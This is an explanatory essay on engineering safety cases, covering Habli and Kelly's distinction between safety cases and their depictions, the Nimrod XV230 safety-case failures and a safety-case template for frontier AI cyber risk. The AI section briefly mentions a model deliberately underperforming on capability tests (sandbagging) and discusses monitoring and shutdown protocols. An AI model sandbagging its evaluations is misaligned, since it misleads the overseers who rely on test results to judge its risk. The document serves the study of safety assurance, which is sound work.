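# Habli and Kelly on safety case depictions and actual safety cases

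## What Habli and Kelly argued in 2007

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system such as an aircraft or a railway is safe enough to operate. Engineers also use the term for the documents that present the argument and the diagrams that summarise it. In *Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases* (2007), Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly tried to distinguish these meanings. Both worked in the University of York's computer science department, and they presented the four-page paper at the Institution of Engineering and Technology's System Safety conference in London that October. They concluded that the safety case is the reasoning about the system's safety, and that the diagram and the report are separate things that may not match it.

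### Safety cases and the notations for drawing them

Regulators used to write detailed codes, for example for construction, and operators could claim safety by meeting them. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes how accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash helped change this. The companies involved knew about safety and had standards to follow, but they had failed to show that they had considered safety systematically and thoroughly. European regulators made developers and operators responsible for arguing that their systems were acceptably safe.

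UK Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's safety standard, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry's online guidance, reproduces this much-quoted definition. Specifying the use and environment matters because almost anything, such as Kelly's example of a house brick, is dangerous in some use.

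The standard separately defines a safety case report as a summary of the safety case's arguments and evidence that also records progress on the safety programme. According to Kelly, typical headings include scope, system description, hazards (potential sources of harm), risk assessment, tests and conclusions. The evidence is usually in other documents. In the safety cases he reviewed, Kelly often found hundreds of pages of analysis but little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives, so the reader had to guess at the argument.

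York researchers developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s to make the argument visible. It has six main elements, which an author connects with lines:

- A goal is a claim to establish, such as "the control system is acceptably safe".
- A strategy is the method for breaking a goal into smaller goals, for instance by taking each hazard in turn.
- A solution is a reference to evidence, such as a set of test results.
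- Context is information the reader needs to interpret another element, such as a definition or a list of hazards.
- An assumption is a statement that the author takes as true without arguing for it.
- A justification is a reason for using a strategy or for accepting a piece of evidence.

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the author starts with a top goal and breaks it down until evidence can support each remaining goal directly. In Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation from the firm Adelard, the author links each claim to evidence or smaller claims and states an argument for why they support it. Both notations have since spread to other fields, including AI, where *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) introduces them to its readers.

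### The gap between the argument and the paperwork

Kelly and his colleagues had been writing about this gap for over a decade. In *Safety Case Development* (1995), Wilson, Kelly and McDermid drew on their experience of the aerospace, automotive, nuclear and rail industries and observed that safety cases often depend on what particular people know. A project usually has a few key individuals who know the system in depth, and the written case omits the assumptions and justifications behind their design decisions or does not make clear how these relate to safety. When the three studied industrial safety cases, they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the argument, but they often then found a convincing one. They added that they did not think most safety cases were flawed.

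In these projects the reasoning was better than the document. Kelly's 2003 paper covers the opposite possibility. He notes that some standards distinguish the safety case as a logical concept from the physical artefact, the report. An organisation can write a document with all the usual headings and call it the safety case, but if the document contains no compelling argument, the organisation still has no safety case. The issue drew wide attention in Britain after the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and the 14 people aboard in 2006. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributes the loss to leaking fuel and an exposed hot pipe.

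### The three entities

Kelly had earlier distinguished the safety case from the safety case report, and the 2007 paper adds the depiction, such as a GSN diagram. In their abstract, Habli and Kelly define the safety case as "the reasoning as to how the system is acceptably safe". A depiction represents that reasoning, though its makers can only hope that it does so faithfully. The report can usefully elaborate on the concepts the argument refers to. A mismatch can arise between any two of the safety case, the depiction and the report.

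The phrase "how the system is acceptably safe" in their definition seems to imply that the system is safe, so it is hard to say whether bad reasoning about an unsafe system counts as a safety case. Kelly's answer in 2003 was that there is no safety case without a compelling argument. The 2007 abstract fits better with the view that safety cases can be stronger or weaker, since Habli and Kelly write there that a safety case's integrity depends mainly on the quality of the reasoning and the trustworthiness of the evidence. This second view is easier to work with because a reviewer can call a safety case weak without first deciding whether it counts as one.

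Habli and Kelly illustrated their point about diagrams by comparing a GSN drawing with René Magritte's 1929 painting *The Treachery of Images*. The Spectator describes the painting as a finely detailed tobacco pipe above a French caption meaning "This is not a pipe". The comparison works as a reminder that a representation and its object are different things, but it is less apt in two respects. An engineer can easily mistake a diagram for the argument, because both consist of claims, whereas nobody mistakes the painting for a pipe. A viewer can also compare the painted pipe with a real one, but a reviewer who wants to compare a diagram with the reasoning behind it has to question the engineers or look for other records.

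Habli and Kelly also warn that a structured graphical notation can create the illusion of a strong case. They do not explain how in the abstract, but one plausible reason is that a GSN diagram looks finished when every goal has something beneath it and every branch ends in a solution, whether the solutions refer to excellent tests or poor ones. A muddled argument might go unnoticed in such a diagram, but it is easier to spot in prose. Kelly quotes a passage from a real industrial safety case that is so full of cross-references to numbered sections and hazards that any reader would stop and ask what it meant.

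It is unclear how often this happens. Kelly reported that companies using GSN understood their arguments better, had better discussions and agreed on an approach sooner. Quicker agreement would be expected whether the notation made arguments clearer or made them look stronger than they were, so it is weak evidence for either. Years later, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins wrote that there was little empirical evidence of what benefits safety cases deliver. Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) still lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice. Habli and Kelly's warning was not a rejection of the notation, since both are listed as contributors to Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011).

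### Where the argument sits in the report

Habli and Kelly describe three places for the argument in a safety case report. It can serve as an executive summary at the start, drive the flow of the whole report, or sit in an appendix. Their abstract does not rank these. Each placement may lead to a different mismatch between the depicted safety case and the actual one, though this is inferred from how such documents work, not taken from the abstract.

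An executive summary has to be short, so its author will tend to cut qualifications first. Suppose the body of the report accepts a test result for only one software version, but the summary cites the result without that limit. A senior official who signs after reading only the summary has then approved a stronger argument than the engineers made. Revisions can also make the summary and the body disagree, because an engineer who corrects a hazard analysis in the body may forget that a diagram at the front depends on it.

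When the report is organized around the argument, each section covers a goal, and the diagram and the text are likely to agree. This is probably the best arrangement for a reader, but the agreement is then little evidence that either one fully reflects the engineers' reasoning. If the engineers had a doubt that fits under no goal, both the diagram and the report will omit it, and a reviewer who compares the two will find them consistent.

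When the diagram is in an appendix, the body usually follows the standard headings, and somebody else, perhaps a consultant, can supply the diagram at a late stage. Wilson and colleagues complained that developers often treated the safety case as a matter of presentation after construction, and that it then failed to capture the engineering judgment behind the design. Putting the diagram in an appendix makes it easy to work this way. The body and diagram can also become inconsistent and stay that way for years if few people read the appendix, and it may then be unclear which one the organisation stands by.

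A depiction can also stop matching the actual safety case over time, wherever the argument is located. Defence Standard 00-56 requires periodic reports, each of which describes the safety case at one point in time. When a component fails in service or an assumption turns out to be wrong, the engineers' reasoning changes, but the latest report is out of date until someone issues another.

### A worked example: software hazards in a press

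Kelly's 2003 paper contains a GSN fragment for the control system of an industrial press. Two strategies support the fragment's top goal, that the control system's logic is fault free.

One strategy is to argue that the system meets all its safety requirements. If the controls jam on, the press halts. If the operator releases the controls before the press passes its point of no return, the press aborts the stroke. If any single component fails, the system halts and sounds a klaxon. The evidence in this branch includes black-box test results, which cover only inputs and outputs, and a state machine that models the controller's states and the transitions between them.

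The other strategy is to argue that the software is free of all identified hazards, and a context box refers to the list of these hazards. The two goals under this strategy are that the press can open unintentionally after the point of no return only if a component fails, and that it can close unintentionally only if a component fails. For the closing goal, Kelly cites a fault tree analysis and the results of tests directed at the hazards. A fault tree traces an unwanted event, in this case a hand trapped in the press because of a command error, back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If every combination includes a component failure, faulty logic alone cannot trap the hand.

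The fragment is easy to follow, and a reader can get from the top goal to the evidence in a minute or two. Before accepting the argument, a reviewer would still need to know several things that are not in the boxes:

- How did the engineers identify the hazards, and who took part? The argument covers the hazards on the list. One that nobody thought of leaves no visible gap in the diagram.
- Why do the two strategies together establish the top goal? Logic could meet every listed requirement, avoid every listed hazard and still contain a fault. GSN has a symbol for justifications, but this fragment has none, and no assumptions either.
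- What were the test results? The solution box holds only a title. It would look the same if a third of the tests had failed.
- Does the software in the press match the state machine, and which version did the engineers test?
- How often do components fail? Both hazard goals trace the danger to component failure, so the safety of the press depends on hardware reliability, which is outside the fragment.

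Kelly drew the fragment to illustrate the symbols, so these omissions are not a criticism of him. Engineers on a real project might have a good answer to every question. Those answers would belong to the safety case in Habli and Kelly's sense, and the report would be the natural place to write them down. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues later proposed a separate "confidence argument" to accompany the safety argument, which would contain some of these answers.

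The example also has a small mismatch between its diagram and text. In the diagram, the words about the point of no return belong to the goal on unintended opening, but in the text Kelly attaches them to the goal on unintended closing. Someone who read only the text would think the argument covered unintended closing in the last part of the stroke, and would have no assurance about a press that starts to close by itself.

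### One argument in several forms

If the safety case is the reasoning, it should survive a change of notation. In 2008 a NASA researcher, Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, took a small GSN argument and rewrote it in five text forms for people who, like him, find diagrams harder than words. The argument is that a control system is acceptably safe because its developers have dealt with three hazards, H1, H2 and H3, and have built the software with the degree of rigour that the hazards call for. H2 is catastrophic. A fault tree analysis puts its probability below one in a million per year, which is the permitted limit. The step about H2 comes out like this:

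| Form | The step about H2 |
|---|---|
| Normal prose | One sentence with the hazard, the analysis, the probability and the limit |
| Structured prose | The same content, with explicit labels for claim, evidence and justification |
| Outline | A numbered claim, with its justification and evidence on the lines below |
| Mathematical proof | Numbered statements for the probability and the limit, then the conclusion that follows from them |
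| LISP style (after the programming language) | Nested brackets around short names for the claim, the justification and the evidence, with no figures |

Each form makes different things easy to check. The proof version explicitly ties the limit to the project's list of tolerable risks. In the LISP version, a reader has to look up each short name to learn that a probability is involved.

Two of the versions contain errors. In the normal prose version, the hazards "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated", where the other versions have "eliminated" instead of "identified". In the proof, the line concluding that all the hazards are under control cites the steps for H2 and H3 but omits the one for H1. A careful reader can correct both errors fairly easily, having already understood the argument the text was meant to express. This is fairly good support for Habli and Kelly, because if the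 document were the safety case, it could contradict itself or fail to persuade, but it could not misstate the safety case. The support is limited because Holloway's argument fits on half a page. In a case running to hundreds of pages, a reviewer may be unable to tell a writing error from a gap in the reasoning.

Holloway's opinion was that text would eventually become the main form, with diagrams in an auxiliary role. He had not evaluated the five forms, and as far as he knew nobody had run an experiment comparing representations of safety arguments. GSN has not faded since. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group updated it thirteen years later in *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon points out that most computer scientists associate formality with rigour, but he doubts that formalising these arguments will improve them.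 Fewer people might be able to read the formal versions, which would leave fewer to notice a mistake.

### Is the safety case a document?

Many engineers would reject Habli and Kelly's definition. Adelard's 1998 safety case manual defined a safety case as "a documented body of evidence" that provides a convincing and valid argument for safety. A Ministry of Defence handbook on ship safety, which Kelly quotes, called it a "comprehensive and structured set of safety documentation". *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on automated vehicles, counts both the GSN model and the documentation behind it as the safety case. Some researchers use the term "implicit safety case" for a rationale that exists only in people's minds. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) calls this term self-contradicting in a footnote, because a safety case requires a documented argument.

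Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, takes a position in between. Confidence in a system rests on people's justified beliefs about it and its environment, and engineers develop and document the justification in an assurance case (the general term for such arguments, about safety or anything else).

The main objection to Habli and Kelly is practical, since a regulator cannot review reasoning that nobody has written down. Engineers retire, and the Ministry recommends written records partly because its own staff turnover is high. It also notes that common law gives written evidence more weight than verbal testimony. All this is true, and it shows that a safety case without a report is of little use to anybody outside the project, but not that the report is the safety case. Habli and Kelly can agree that engineers must write their reasoning down and still maintain that a reviewer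 should ask whether the document matches it.

The version of the objection that concerns the mirror image is harder to answer, because engineers do not always have a finished argument in their heads before they draw it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) quotes a safety analyst who said that when people try to document the argument, they "start realizing all the questions" in their minds. Wilson and colleagues likewise expected a developer who laid out the goals to spot flaws before the assessor did. For these engineers, drawing the argument produced part of the reasoning. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) more modestly describes the diagram as "a visual index into the safety reasoning", which suggests that it need not contain all of that reasoning.

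The definition also leaves open whose reasoning counts. A large project has dozens of engineers, and Kelly thought the biggest problem with free-text arguments was getting everyone involved to understand them in the same way. If the lead designer believes the press is safe because of the klaxon, and the software team believes it is safe because of the abort function, the definition does not determine whether the project has one safety case or two. The documentary view avoids this problem because there is one approved text. But that text may represent an agreement that does not exist, and a reviewer could find out only by asking both teams the same questions.

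## The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230 was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that had been in RAF service since 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed in 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

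### Who wrote it and who checked it

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. According to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

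BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, so together they made up less than 70% of the total. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and, in Haddon-Cave's judgment, deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them.

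Haddon-Cave later said that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". He called the result "paper safety", meaning documents that declare a system safe without making it safer. The people who flew and serviced the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss had no part in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The full version was accessible only from a single computer terminal at a BAE Systems site, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which the regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, wrote for the organisations that now have to produce these cases.

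BAE Systems responded to the Review that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). This claim has some merit, because the presence of enemy forces cut short the investigation of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Haddon-Cave had no doubt about what ignited the fuel, but he could only rank the possible sources of the fuel by likelihood, with an overflow during refuelling first and a leaking fuel coupling second. In both accounts fuel reached a very hot pipe, so the safety case should have dealt with that hazard whichever is right.

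### One hazard, from the aircraft to the paperwork

The pipe was the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air through a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. Hawker Siddeley fitted it in about 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a supplementary air-conditioning pack that drew on the duct, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling. After that change, a tank could overflow during refuelling through a valve just forward of the bay. The fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and re-enter through joints and seals. Pipes in this area reached about 400 degrees.

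According to the overflow account, no part of the aircraft broke. The valve and the duct both worked as designed, and the danger came from placing them so close together. Routine maintenance would not have revealed this, but a zone-by-zone hazard analysis might have.

The Military Aviation Authority compares what the safety case stated with the condition and use of the real aircraft:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
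|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the zone | The zone had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot-air ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The Review counted 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |
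| No mention of the risk from the overflow valve | Earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from it and re-enter the fuselage |

Anyone who did the arithmetic should have suspected that the leak figure was wrong. If it applied to the whole aircraft, 30 leaks in a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 Nimrods flying nonstop. If it applied to each coupling, fewer flying hours would be needed, but the regulator still considers the figure far too optimistic.

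The danger from the duct was recorded as Hazard H73, which BAE Systems left "Open" and "Unclassified" at the handover. In November 2004 a duct to the air-conditioning pack ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Even though the safety case was still unfinished, nobody considered what the incident meant for it, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The project team eventually classified H73 as "Tolerable".

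### Mismatches and plain mistakes

Some of these failures fit Habli and Kelly's distinction well. The clearest mismatch arose at the handover, when the customer left the meetings believing that the work was complete, although BAE Systems' reports left the unfinished hazards open, many with a vague recommendation for further work. BAE Systems was more honest in the written reports than in presenting them, and a customer who read them carefully could have found the gap.

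People probably also trusted the aircraft for a different reason from the one in the documents. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If so, the real argument for safety was the fleet's record, and the hazard analysis was written afterwards because regulations required it. The argument from the record was weak, because by 2005 the fleet had flown with the permanent refuelling equipment for only about 16 years, and the RAF had been using the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s. A reviewer could easily have raised both points if the safety case had stated this argument.

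Most entries in the table are of a different kind. Whoever wrote that the bay had fire suppression probably believed it, in which case the document accurately recorded mistaken reasoning. The same goes for the "Tolerable" rating. The valve's omission is harder to classify because it depends on whose reasoning counts. The authors neither considered nor reported the risk, so if only their reasoning counts, there was no mismatch. But the RAF already had experience of fuel escaping from that valve, and if the safety case includes what the operators knew, the report omitted a crucial part of it.

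The plain mistakes probably mattered more to the crew of XV230. With an honest handover, the project team would have known that H73 was unresolved, but the team later assessed the outstanding risks anyway and got this one wrong. It might have taken more care, or given the job to someone more senior, if it had known at the outset how much was left. Even so, Habli and Kelly's distinction doesn't help a reviewer catch a false statement that everyone involved believes, and catching this one required someone to inspect the bay.

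### Haddon-Cave and Kelly on diagrams

The Review lists a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general. One is that consultants with little practical knowledge of an aircraft produced large amounts of paperwork in back offices, including "outsized" GSN charts. Another is that safety cases were self-fulfilling prophecies, which argued that an aircraft was safe without examining why it might be unsafe.

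In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave directed the second criticism at GSN itself. He said its top goal is to prove that the subject is "fault free", and warned that logic should drive the answer, not the other way round. He also said he had seen GSN drawings yards long, and that people find false comfort in complexity.

The point about the top goal is only partly fair, because any argument has a conclusion and the author still has to support it. Haddon-Cave also called the diagram a fault tree analysis, which is a different technique. His confusion is useful in showing what GSN lacks. An engineer drawing a fault tree has to think about how things go wrong, whereas one filling in a GSN diagram can look only for evidence that they go right.

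Haddon-Cave took much of his advice on this from York. He recommended "Are Safety Cases Working?", which Kelly published in January 2008, three months after the paper with Habli, and suggested it should be compulsory reading for people who sell safety cases. In the 2017 speech he also quoted Habli and Kelly's warning that graphical depictions can give an "illusion of truth".

Kelly's article describes seven traps, and the Military Aviation Authority summarises them all. The last is "the illusion of pictures". Complex, coloured and hyperlinked diagrams dazzle both their makers and their viewers, who become overconfident. Kelly compared this to the older habit of arguing by weight of paper. The quality of an argument cannot be judged by counting the boxes or colours in its diagram. He wanted developers and reviewers to keep asking whether the reasoning was adequate.

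Another trap in the same article, "the approximation to the truth", is closer to what went wrong with the Nimrod. Kelly's example is a GSN goal claiming that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, with the hazard log as the evidence. The diagram looks simple because all the complications are in the log. It would have looked the same for the Nimrod, even though 40% of the entries in the aircraft's hazard log were open.

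Kelly called the "document-centric view", in which the aim of the work is to produce a document, the biggest trap. The other four are:

- writing the safety case after the design is final, and making excuses for what does not work
- following a standard structure so closely that every safety case looks alike
- leaving the safety case on a shelf
- having people who can write safety cases but too few who can challenge them.

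These ideas have lasted in official guidance. The inspectors' guide from the ONR, the British nuclear regulator, has an appendix on the shortcomings and traps that the Review identified. The Military Aviation Authority repeats Kelly's warning that a report can exist without a safety case. Practice has changed less, although Haddon-Cave said in a 2013 speech (Judiciary of England and Wales, *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*) that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The Authority's manual, written several years later, says that safety cases are "all too often" just stores of evidence with nothing linking it to a claim. Haddon-Cave had also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", but the manual still uses the old name.

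### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases could do harm even if they cost nothing. Her main concern was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. An engineer whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. The Nimrod safety case, for example, began from the assumption that the aircraft was safe.

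Leveson's criticism is more basic than Habli and Kelly's. If she is right, the bias affects the reasoning before anyone draws a diagram, and even a faithful depiction will reproduce it.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases* (2021), conceded much of this. They rejected as false the premise that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development, but called the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism that deserves consideration. Wilkinson, a risk consultant, conceded less in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He found most of Leveson's conclusions sensible but thought that mature regimes such as the UK's had mostly put them into practice already. His view of the UK is hard to accept for military aircraft, because only two years before Leveson's paper Haddon-Cave had called the Ministry of Defence's safety case regime "ineffective and wasteful".

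A contributor to a system safety mailing list suggested in *Measurement + Control* (2013) that safety cases can also help to combat the bias by making the reasons for a belief explicit, presumably because other people can then attack them. The same writer admitted that the many safety cases written in retrospect support Leveson, and that "that's not proper use of safety cases" becomes a weaker reply each time. Both effects could be real. Explicit reasons help if a capable critic reads them, but QinetiQ approved the Nimrod work without reading it.

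### The evidence that safety cases help

Measurement could settle the dispute, but Habli and colleagues judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor. The main study they found relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. They considered reports of successful large projects little more than detailed anecdotes. Companies rarely publish safety cases or share data, and few funders pay for this research. Habli and colleagues did not conclude that safety cases fail, and pointed out that most other safety activities have not been shown to work either.

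In their 2021 paper, Habli and his colleagues also list weaknesses that researchers have reported in safety case concepts and practice. They cite the 2007 paper as an example of "the complexity of the notion itself". Habli co-wrote both papers, so this is not a hostile reading, but the distinction that was meant to clear up a confusion in 2007 is now cited as a sign that the concept is hard to use. The 2021 paper mentions the safety case and the report but not the depiction.

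The three outlined a study of aircraft software to show what better evidence would look like. It would compare a safety case in GSN with a table of hazards and with the free-text records that an aviation software standard requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to measure how well engineers understood how software failures contribute to hazards. They would then use safety reports over five years to check whether software caused fewer incidents. The three suggested that a clearer argument might make little difference for wheel brakes on a piloted airliner, which engineers understand well, but might reduce incidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft. They expected the study to be expensive and doubted that industry would pay for it.

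This design would not test the warning about pictures, because the GSN version differs from the other two in having both an explicit argument and a diagram, and either could explain a better result. A direct test could take much less work. Researchers could plant flaws in one argument, give it to some reviewers as a diagram and to others as prose, and compare how many flaws each group found and how confident each group was. If Habli and Kelly's warning is right, the diagram group would be more confident than its results justified.

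### Hawkins's proposed remedy

In 2025 Hawkins, one of the three, proposed a method for writing compelling safety cases. He judged practice to be mixed despite the spread of notations and techniques, and gave the Nimrod as the clearest example of what goes wrong. Besides confirmation bias, he wants to correct the habits of leaving the safety case until development is complete and treating it as a paperwork exercise. He asks engineers to examine why a system may be unsafe as well as why it is safe, while they can still change the design. He argues that leaving the safety case late makes confirmation bias worse because by then there is more pressure to show that the system is safe.

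Hawkins supports the view that safety cases are crucial by citing Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a properly prepared safety case would have saved XV230. The accident shows that somebody needed to examine the dry bay afresh, but a thorough inspection without a safety case might have found the same problem, so the accident is weaker evidence for this view than Hawkins suggests.

His advice on timing would also have come too late for the Nimrod, which was over 30 years old when work on its safety case began. The best opportunities to apply it were in 1979 and 1989, when engineers were designing the modifications. For old aircraft, Haddon-Cave instead endorsed the advice of Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, who thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that the original designers should have written. They recommended starting from how people operate the aircraft now,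 identifying the hazards and checking whether the controls are adequate. For the Nimrod, that would have meant asking the crews at Kinloss when the duct was hot.

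## A safety-case template for frontier AI models

The Nimrod's engineers could have found the danger by inspecting the aircraft and tracing its pipes. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can rarely trace a dangerous ability to a part of the model, so their safety arguments depend heavily on tests of what it can do. In November 2024 Arthur Goemans and six colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, an early proposal for organising such an argument. A developer would complete the template to argue that a particular model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

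### From the top claim to the tests

Goemans and colleagues call this an inability argument, meaning that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. They chose it because it is the simplest kind and because developers already relied on it, often implicitly, when they cited test results to justify releasing a model. They also mention arguments from control (safeguards would prevent the harm) and from trustworthiness (the model could cause harm but consistently behaves well).

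The template's main claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A complete safety case would also cover other dangers, such as loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but these are outside the template's scope. It puts no number on "unacceptable", on the grounds that nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for these models. It also leaves others to weigh the risk against the model's benefits.

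The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, uses the AI model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The template has seven tiers of attacker, from novices to well-resourced states, and an AI model provides "uplift" if it lets an attacker perform at a higher tier. The next tier above the technical non-expert is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

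This definition misses increases in volume. Under it, an AI model that let an apprentice launch a hundred times as many attacks of the same quality would provide no uplift. The authors leave this gap for further research. They also advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, arguing that an AI model that fails at these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This inference is probably less reliable for AI models than for people, because AI models can fail at easy tasks and succeed at harder ones.

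Testers cannot attack real infrastructure, so they use capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks. The solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. These exercises are easy to grade, but a low score is reassuring only if the exercises resemble real attacks. The template therefore includes a side-claim that the exercises and pass marks are adequate, which the developer would support with expert opinion or by testing people of known skill.

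### One branch, from claim to evidence

The table follows the example of the data analyst down to a test result.

| Step | What the authors provide | What is still a placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The claim | The model, the form of release and the acceptable level of risk |
| Conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk | A few example risk models | The full list and the reasons for choosing it |
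| The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to a higher tier | Definitions of the tiers | Expert support for this risk model |
| The model stays below a threshold on vulnerability discovery | The type of exercise and a possible source of exercises | The exercises and the threshold score |
| It does so in a suitable test | Three possible set-ups: automated, automated with human help, and people using the model | The choice of set-ups and the reasons for it |
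| The test result | An example of how to word the claim | The score, the records and an independent review |

The example wording says the system "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline". A system that exactly matched the apprentices would satisfy this, but the risk model requires it to stay below their level. A developer could easily correct the wording, but someone filling in the boxes one at a time might not notice the problem.

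The developer also has to show that the testers tried hard enough. They might have used poor prompts or too few tools, or the model might have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues suggest evidence such as independent review of the test records and extra training on examples of successful attacks. They also list "defeaters", reasons why a claim may fail despite the evidence. For example, a hostile state may have a private database of vulnerabilities and train the model better than the testers did. The proposed remedy is a sufficiently cautious threshold, which the template again leaves blank.

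The template leaves some claims as assumptions, including the claim that conventional and novel attacks together cover every relevant attack. The paper calls this logically true because the two are opposites, but its definitions don't support that. Conventional attacks use techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", whereas novel ones use "currently unknown methods". A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has yet used fits neither definition.

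### What the authors claim for it

Goemans and colleagues call the template a proof of concept. They write that it does not guarantee safety, that some of its claims could be false, and that a comprehensive safety case for a frontier model did not seem feasible at the time. They hope it will lead to more rigorous reasoning, and to disagreements about specific steps instead of about safety in general. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which appeared a month earlier and shares two authors with their paper, contains a simpler sketch of an inability argument, with a similar disclaimer that it might be neither sufficient nor sound.

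The AI Security Institute is somewhat more confident in its web page announcing the work, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. It considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, and invites developers to apply it to real systems. The template is least useful for the models that people worry about most because, as the Institute warns, confidence should fall as test scores approach the thresholds and doubts about the tests matter more.

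In Habli and Kelly's terms, the template is a depiction that doesn't represent an actual safety case, because the "AI System" in its boxes is hypothetical. This isn't a flaw in a template. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a template as a blueprint for constructing a concrete safety case. That paper, written mainly by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, extends the idea beyond cyber risk. It classifies claims, arguments and evidence, and provides four reusable argument patterns.

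A mismatch can arise when a developer fills in the template. A developer that decided to release a model because it did badly on the tests would record that reasoning, but one that decided for commercial reasons and looked for support afterwards could write the same words. Kelly's warning about standard structures that make every safety case look alike applies here.

### Evidence without an argument

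The most detailed criticism from safety engineers is in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who all work at York. The preprint's reference list omits Habli's 2007 paper with Kelly, so applying that paper's distinction between safety case depictions and actual safety cases to AI templates is an inference that the three do not make themselves.

They point out that people who propose safety cases for AI usually appeal to their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and that this appeal fails if AI developers do not adopt those industries' methods. This is fair, but Habli and colleagues found in 2021 that the evidence for safety cases was poor, so even an AI developer who copied the methods faithfully would not be copying a proven success.

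Their specific objection to the template is that its claim about novel cyberattacks rests on evidence with no argument in between. They are right about the layout. Goemans and colleagues list three kinds of evidence directly under the claim: adequate monitoring for new attacks, a protocol for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. For most other broad claims, they include a numbered argument explaining how the claim divides into parts.

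Evidence can properly support a claim directly, as it normally does for the lowest goals in GSN and for several narrow claims in the template. Goemans and colleagues say that a claim should be specific enough for evidence to substantiate it. The claim that "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", as Feakins and colleagues quote it, is far too broad for that. In the accompanying text, Goemans and colleagues aim only for no *unacceptable* risk, but monitoring does not establish this either, because it shows that the developer might notice an attack and not that the attack would do little harm.

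The missing argument would be roughly that novel attacks will develop slowly enough for the developer to detect and stop them before they cause unacceptable harm. Goemans and colleagues evidently had this in mind, because their defeaters are objections to it. They note that harm may come faster than anyone can respond, especially with open-source models, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. The reader has to infer the argument from these objections.

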